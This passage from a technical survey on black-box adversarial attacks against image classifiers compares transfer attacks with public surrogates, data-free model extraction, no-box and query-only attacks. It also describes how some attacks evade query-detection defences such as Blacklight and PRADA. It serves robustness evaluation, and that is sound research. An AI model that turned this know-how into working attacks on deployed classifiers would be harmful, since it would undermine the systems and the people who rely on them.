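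Comparing random and single-scanner samples of the same size and overlap would show the effect of similarity. Comparing different sizes within one kind of sample would show the effect of amount. Because the design includes every combination, it would also show whether the effects depend on each other. For example, overlap might matter a great deal with 400 scans and hardly at all with 4,000.

An adaptive attack needs separate surrogates for each target because the labels differ between targets. The defended targets alone need 120 surrogates, fewer than the 140 in the nine-defence comparison. The hospital should allow the same number of queries at every sample size. The cancellation is less exact here because the same surrogate no longer attacks both target A and target B.

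Measuring gradients would help explain the results. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) reports that attack success correlates strongly with how closely a surrogate's gradients match the target's and how smoothly the surrogate's output varies with the input. If overlap helps by aligning the gradients, the match should be closer for surrogates trained on inside samples than for those trained on outside samples of the same size.

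If overlap has a large effect, keeping the scans secret protects the classifier even against people with similar scans of their own. If the effect is close to zero, another hospital's archive is about as dangerous as a leak of the same size, and secrecy helps only where similar data is scarce. The hospital should run the series both with random initial weights and with the public pretrained model it intends to use, since shared pretraining could make the retina classifiers easy to fool even when the attacker has none of their training images.

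## Attacks that need little or none of the training data

In the nine-defence comparison, the attacker with 1% of CIFAR-10 trains a surrogate from random weights, so the surrogate learns only from 500 images and the target's labels. A real attacker has other sources of knowledge. Bortsova and colleagues' retina classifiers were easy to fool without any of their training scans, because the surrogate and target had the same ImageNet pretraining. An attacker may also be able to download a trained classifier for the same task, or search for a weak point by querying the target, without training anything.

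### Public models as surrogates

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* tests nine attacks on 181 public models. The CIFAR-10 targets were 12 undefended models and 66 defended ones from RobustBench, a public collection that ranks defended models by robustness. The surrogates came from the same sources. The attacks made no queries and changed each pixel by at most 8/255. The table gives the average percentage of test images the targets misclassified. The defended surrogate is the model in the middle of the robustness ranking.

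| Attack | Undefended targets, undefended surrogate | Undefended targets, defended surrogate | Defended targets, undefended surrogate | Defended targets, defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 6.0 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| AutoAttack | 96.6 | 16.6 | 13.9 | 25.1 |
| VNI-FGSM | 85.6 | 29.8 | 15.7 | 29.5 |
| LGV | 98.4 | 91.9 | 15.3 | 18.7 |
| Mean of all nine | 77.4 | 26.8 | 14.8 | 21.3 |

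An attacker who already has a trained surrogate can use AutoAttack or VNI-FGSM, a refinement of MIM, with no images except the ones to be altered. This attacker holds 0% of the target's training data, but the surrogate was usually trained on all of it. LGV does require data, because it trains the surrogate further.

AutoAttack made undefended targets misclassify about 96% of the images they would otherwise have got right. In the nine-defence comparison, the adaptive attacker with all 50,000 photographs reached 74.1% against the undefended network, using a larger perturbation and hundreds of thousands of queries. The two studies used different targets and attack methods, and the newer study's undefended surrogates and targets came from one code repository and probably shared a training recipe, which would help the attacker. Even so, an attacker who can download a good CIFAR-10 classifier has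 little reason to train a poor one on 500 photographs.

Defended targets were much harder to fool. VNI-FGSM's success rate against them, corrected for images they misclassify without an attack, was about 4% with an undefended surrogate and 20% with a defended one. The attacker doesn't need the most robust public model as a surrogate. Across ten defended surrogates, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and the attack's success rate was between −0.5 and 0.5 for every attack.

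The study's main argument is that a defender may gain by hiding whether a model has a defence, since the attacker then has to guess which surrogate to use, though by the study's own calculations the gain is small. An attacker who can choose among the nine attacks gains nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 percentage points on ImageNet from knowing whether the model is defended. Being able to use defended surrogates at all gains the attacker 12.6 points on CIFAR-10, so the evaluator's choice of surrogate matters far more than the defender's secrecy.

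Awad and colleagues found a larger effect on ImageNet. They used four small architectures as surrogates and eight large ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, and altered 2,000 photographs by up to 16/255. Most of the large adversarially trained networks classify between 59% and 69% of unaltered photographs correctly. Their accuracy fell modestly, to 48%, when the attack used ordinary surrogates, but to 13% when it used adversarially trained ones. Awad and colleagues are releasing all their models, so other attackers can use them.

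The studies disagree about which surrogates work better against undefended targets. Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained surrogates also did more damage to these targets, reducing accuracy to 26.6%, compared with 32.9% for ordinary surrogates. Undefended surrogates were ahead on ImageNet by about 25 points in the transparency study and by 35 in *RobustBlack*. The most likely reason is that the strength of the adversarial training differed. Awad and colleagues trained with perturbations of 2/255, while the other two studies took their defended surrogates from RobustBench, where the standard ImageNet bound is 4/255. *RobustBlack* distinguishes "mildly robust" surrogates from the "extremely robust" ones it uses. Awad and colleagues also used larger perturbations in their attacks, which may have contributed.

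The *RobustBlack* results against robust targets agree with those of the other two, though the gains are modest. Robust surrogates raised the attack success rate by 6.4 points on average, with the largest gains against the strongest defences. The success rate of BASES, which reweights several surrogates according to the target's outputs, rose from 1.3% to 12.6% against one robust vision transformer.

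In tests by Wang and colleagues, the newer method GRA still outperformed MIM when the target had a defence. Against HGD, which removes noise from the image before classification, MIM succeeded 17.9% of the time and GRA 73.6%. Against DiffPure, which cleans the image with a diffusion model, the rates were 13.3% and 41.3%. The gap was much smaller against an adversarially trained network (40.6% and 49.7%), and most of the successes for both methods were probably images that the network misclassifies even without an attack.

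When a good public surrogate exists, a leak of 500 training images helps the attacker little, and even the full training set may help only a little more. This depends on the target's task also being public, since an attacker can't download, for example, a classifier trained on one hospital's scans with that hospital's labels.

### Images from elsewhere

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, object, as Richards and colleagues do, that transfer experiments usually give the attacker the target's training data and class list. They report that both advantages inflate success rates.

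For a stricter test, they collected about two million pictures from Flickr and Google for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They checked a small selection of classes by hand, threw out about a quarter of the pictures, and trained surrogates on roughly 1,000 pictures per class. The simplest surrogates only separated one class from all the others. Perturbations made with these lowered the accuracy of public ImageNet classifiers by 10.7 to 20.5 points on average, depending on the design of the network that generated them. An attacker with no training images and a crude surrogate can therefore do some damage, though much less than the undefended surrogates did in the transparency study.

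An attacker who can query the target doesn't need images from the same task. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes ways to copy a model using its outputs, including *Knockoff Nets* (2019), in which the attacker starts with a pretrained network and trains it on the target's outputs for images from another domain. The pretrained network can already detect edges and shapes, so it only has to learn how the target uses them to classify images.

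Data-free extraction uses no real images. *DaST* (2020) and data-free model extraction, or DFME (2021), train a generator alongside the surrogate. The generator makes images, the target labels them, and the surrogate learns from the labels. According to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the generator in a related method, MAZE, searches for images on which the surrogate and target disagree most, because the surrogate learns the most from them.

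To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement D changes with the image x, which depends partly on the target's hidden gradient. The attacker estimates it from queries:

∇D(x) ≈ (c/m) Σᵢ [D(x + huᵢ) − D(x)] / h · uᵢ,

where u₁, …, uₘ are random directions, h is a small step and c a scaling constant. Each image then costs m + 1 queries. With ten directions, a budget of 100,000 queries covers only about 9,000 images. Hard labels make matters worse, because a small step rarely changes the label and the estimate is then zero. Later methods for hard labels encourage the generator to cover all the classes, or make images near the decision boundaries and reuse them to save queries.

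*DiMEx* (2026) addresses what it calls the cold start of these methods. An untrained generator produces near-noise, so the surrogate learns almost nothing from the first queries. DiMEx starts from a diffusion model, which already produces realistic pictures, and searches that model's inputs for informative ones. Its attacker has no images from the target's domain and typically fewer than 100,000 queries. That is up to 25 times as many as the nine-defence comparison gives the attacker with 500 photographs, but only about a quarter of what it gives the attacker with 50,000. Realistic queries are also harder to detect, and *DiMEx* reports that they defeat PRADA, a defence that looks for suspicious distances between successive queries.

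*Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) describes a simpler version. The attacker writes prompts for Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, sends each generated picture to the target once and keeps only the top predicted label. The attacker then trains the surrogate on these labeled pictures, without any real photographs.

"Data-free" here means without the target's training data. An attacker who generates images with Stable Diffusion still relies on the large collection of captioned web pictures from which the model learned what ships look like. The model would help much less against a classifier trained on private chest scans. Extraction research also usually measures how closely the surrogate matches the target's outputs, which was a poor predictor of attack success in Papernot and colleagues' traffic-sign experiment.

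### Twenty images and no queries

*Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) considers an attacker who cannot query the target, has no public model, and has at most 20 images from two classes. None of these images came from the target's training set, so the attacker held 0% of the training data. An ordinary classifier trained on 20 images memorises them, so Li and colleagues instead trained an auto-encoder, a network whose encoder compresses an image and whose decoder rebuilds an image from the compressed version.

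Their best method picks one image from each class as a prototype and trains the network to turn every image into the prototype of its class. It minimises

L = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖Dec(Enc(xᵢ)) − p(yᵢ)‖²,

where p(yᵢ) is the prototype for the class of image xᵢ. The network can only do this by learning what separates the two classes. The attacker then perturbs an image so that the output moves away from its own prototype and towards the other one, and finally strengthens the change in the encoder's internal features.

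The table shows the average accuracy of eight ImageNet classifiers on the resulting images, with a bound of 0.1. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Surrogate | Training images | Accuracy of targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 20 | 81.3% |
| Plain auto-encoder | 20 | 57.8% |
| Auto-encoder that undoes rotations | 20 | 45.4% |
| Auto-encoder with prototypes, 20 decoders | 20 | 31.3% |
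| Pretrained ResNet-50 | 1,200,000 | 36.3% |

The first four rows use the same amount of data, yet the targets' accuracy ranges from 81% to 31%. A researcher who trained an ordinary classifier at every data share would have recorded the 81% and attributed the attack's weakness to the lack of data.

The comparison with the pretrained ResNet-50 is less impressive than it looks, because Li and colleagues seem to have attacked that surrogate with only the basic iterative method, which transfers poorly, while using the extra step on internal features for their own surrogates. A bound of 0.1 is also more than six times the 4/255 in *RobustBlack*. And the attacker has to train a new surrogate for every image, for up to 15,000 steps.

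The only defended target, an adversarially trained ResNet, kept an accuracy of 39.2% under the new attack and 54.1% under the attack with an ordinary classifier trained on 20 images. On a commercial service that recognises celebrities, attacks using surrogates trained on ten face images each lowered accuracy from 100% to 15.4%, while a surrogate trained on millions of faces lowered it to 14.3%. The gap was wider at a perturbation bound of 0.08, where accuracy was 33.7% with the ten-image surrogates and 21.9% with the larger one.

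The later *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines this "no-box" attacker as someone who has neither the target's training data nor its outputs, but holds some images that the target probably classifies correctly. It also requires the sample to be small, because an attacker with as many images as the target was trained on could train a similar model even if the original data stayed secret.

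*Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* (2022) describes an attack that doesn't even need a surrogate model. The attacker weakens an image's fine detail, which classifiers rely on heavily, and adds artificial detail in its place. The method fooled ten well-known ImageNet models 98.13% of the time on average. A defence that smooths or compresses images might remove much of the added pattern, so a result on ordinary models may not hold for ComDefend or a purifier. But the attack takes very little computation, and a defence that fails against it is seriously vulnerable however much of the training data the attacker holds.

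### Searching with queries alone

A decision-based attacker needs one image, the one to be altered, and hard labels from the target. In HopSkipJump, for example, the attacker starts from a very different image that the target already puts in another class, then blends the two and uses a binary search to find the point where the label changes. Ten queries locate that point to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two images.

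The attacker next adds small random changes to the boundary image and records which of them produce a wrong label. The attacker then averages the directions of the changes, reversing those that kept the correct label, to estimate which direction leads toward the wrong class. Taking a step in that direction and running another binary search gives a boundary image closer to the original. The attacker repeats the cycle until the perturbation is small enough or the queries run out.

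Mahmood and colleagues left such attacks out of their comparison because randomised defences disrupt them. Near a boundary, a little noise can change the label, which causes errors in the binary search and makes the average of directions unreliable. They cite earlier findings that small random noise on the input may be enough to stop these attacks. They also excluded score-based attacks, because a form of gradient masking can neutralise them.

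The argument about randomness applies only to BaRT, ComDefend, the Distribution Classifier and Odds, which add randomness to the input. The other five defences (BUZz, ADP, ECOC, k-WTA and Feature Distillation) do not, so a decision-based attack would have been a reasonable test of them.

Randomness can also be averaged away. *ADS-C* (2026), which proposes a defence against model copying, argues that an attacker can undo any randomness that changes from query to query by sending the same input repeatedly and combining the answers. The paper uses the argument to justify its own, deterministic design and doesn't test it on BaRT or Odds. The cost is easy to estimate, though. Suppose the target chooses between two labels and gives the more common one with probability p. The chance that a majority vote over n queries gets it wrong is at most

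exp(−2n(p − ½)²).

If p is 0.9, ten queries keep this below 5%. If p is 0.6, it takes about 150. An attack that needs 300 queries per image against a fixed target might need between 3,000 and 45,000, and even more very close to the boundary. Mahmood and colleagues were right that randomness hinders these attacks, but against an attacker with unlimited queries it mostly increases the number of queries needed. *RobustBlack* cites a similar case in which preprocessing the input made attacks seven times less effective, until the attackers took the preprocessing into account.

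Adversarial training is harder to overcome. Against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in *RobustBlack*, the decision-based SignFlip attack succeeded 4.3% of the time and the score-based Square attack 16.1%. Square was the strongest attack in that test, and it uses no surrogate or training data. No attack that relied on ordinary surrogates, with or without queries, succeeded more than 4% of the time.

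Defenders can also watch for many nearly identical queries. The Blacklight system computes a fingerprint of each query and counts matches. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes a variant of its attack that adds random noise to each step so that the fingerprints differ.

An attack that relies only on queries needs a large number of them when the attacker has many images to alter. At 300 queries per image, it has used more than 4,000 by the fourteenth image, whereas a surrogate built with 4,000 queries can be reused for any number of images. Someone who wants one altered scan accepted may prefer the query-only attack, while someone with thousands of malicious files would probably train the surrogate.

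### An attack with a guarantee

Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, combine a surrogate with a search around one image, and prove that under certain conditions the search must succeed. The attacker draws 10,000 images that were set aside from the same dataset, picks the 299 most similar to the image under attack, and has the target label them. These and the image itself form the surrogate's first training set. The attack then proceeds in rounds:

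1. Train the surrogate on all the labelled images.
2. Use MIM to find an adversarial example for the surrogate within the permitted region, and submit it to the target.
3. If the target gives the correct label after all, add the failed example to the training set with that label, shrink the region around it, and start again.

Let zⱼ be the example from round j. The shrinking makes each example lie closer to the one before, by a factor t just below 1. Let L be the largest rate at which the surrogate's scores can change, and κ the margin by which it must prefer the right label on every training image. Once

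t^(n−1) · ε · L ≤ κ,

the examples from rounds n − 1 and n are so close together that the surrogate must give both the same label. It learned its label for the earlier example from the target. So if the newer one fools the surrogate, the earlier one must already have fooled the target, and the attack would have stopped there.

With the paper's ε = 0.125 and t = 0.99, and invented values of L = 10 and κ = 0.1, the guarantee applies only after about 250 rounds. The experiments allowed at most 500 queries per image and used about 300 of them for the first training set, which left at most about 200. Under these values, the successful attacks therefore finished before the guarantee applied.

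A larger limitation is that the proof assumes the surrogate can be fooled in every round. If the target is robust around an image, so that no permitted change affects its label, the surrogate learns the correct label for each failed example, with a margin, until no adversarial example remains in the shrunken region. The assumption then fails, and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem therefore cannot show that a given target is vulnerable before anyone runs the attack. Chistyakova and Pautov say that an attacker can check the assumption in practice, and they list relaxing it as future work. The proof also assumes that the target always gives the same answer for the same input, which excludes randomised defences.

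The attack succeeded on all 100 images against each of two undefended targets, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. On CIFAR-10 with hard labels, it needed 291 queries per image against the ResNet-50. The largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.061, compared with 0.082 for HopSkipJump and 0.071 for GeoDA, a similar attack. All three averages exceed the bound of 0.05 in the nine-defence comparison, so many of these successes would have counted as failures there. HopSkipJump also had little chance to improve, because it used 100 of its roughly 300 queries for each estimate of a direction.

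On ImageNet, the average change against the ResNet-50 was 0.153, more than the stated search region of 0.125, so some runs must have used a wider region. In all of these tests, the attacker had none of the training images but had 10,000 others from the same source. For many private classifiers, such a pool would be as hard to get as leaked training data.

### What to add at the low end of a sweep

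A sweep on CIFAR-10 could include these attackers next to the usual one with 1% of the data.

| Attacker | Real images besides those to be altered | Queries | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual 1% level | 500 | 4,000 | Random weights |
| Public surrogate, 0% | None | None | One ordinary and one adversarially trained public model |
| Public surrogate, 1% | 500 | 4,000 | The same models, trained further on the target's labels |
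| Generated images, 0% | None | 4,000 | Pictures from a public image generator |
| Query-only | None | 300 per altered image, then 3,000 | No surrogate |

The 0% rows give a baseline for judging a leak. Let s(d) be the success rate of a surrogate trained from scratch with data share d, and b that of the best attack that needs no training data. An attacker who can choose between the two gains

max(0, s(d) − b)

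from the leak. Against the undefended CIFAR-10 network, s rises from 20.7% at 1% of the data to 74.1% at 100%, an increase of 53 points. If a public surrogate already achieved 50%, a leak of 1% or 25% would add nothing and a full leak would add 24 points. The leaked images might also improve the public surrogate, which is why the table has a row for the two together.

There are good reasons to train the surrogate from scratch. The attacker then starts with no other knowledge, so the curve shows what the images themselves contribute. With a pretrained surrogate, a flat curve could mean either that the data doesn't help an attacker or that the surrogate had already learned from the same data. Public models also improve every year, so a result that depends on one soon becomes hard to compare with newer work. For some classifiers, such as one for the output of a company's own sensors, no useful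 public model exists.

The reply is a good reason to keep the from-scratch curve, but not to treat the 1% point as the risk from an attacker with little data, who is free to use everything in the table. The extra rows also take little work to add, because the public surrogates at 0% need no training and an evaluator can reuse their adversarial examples against every defence in the comparison.
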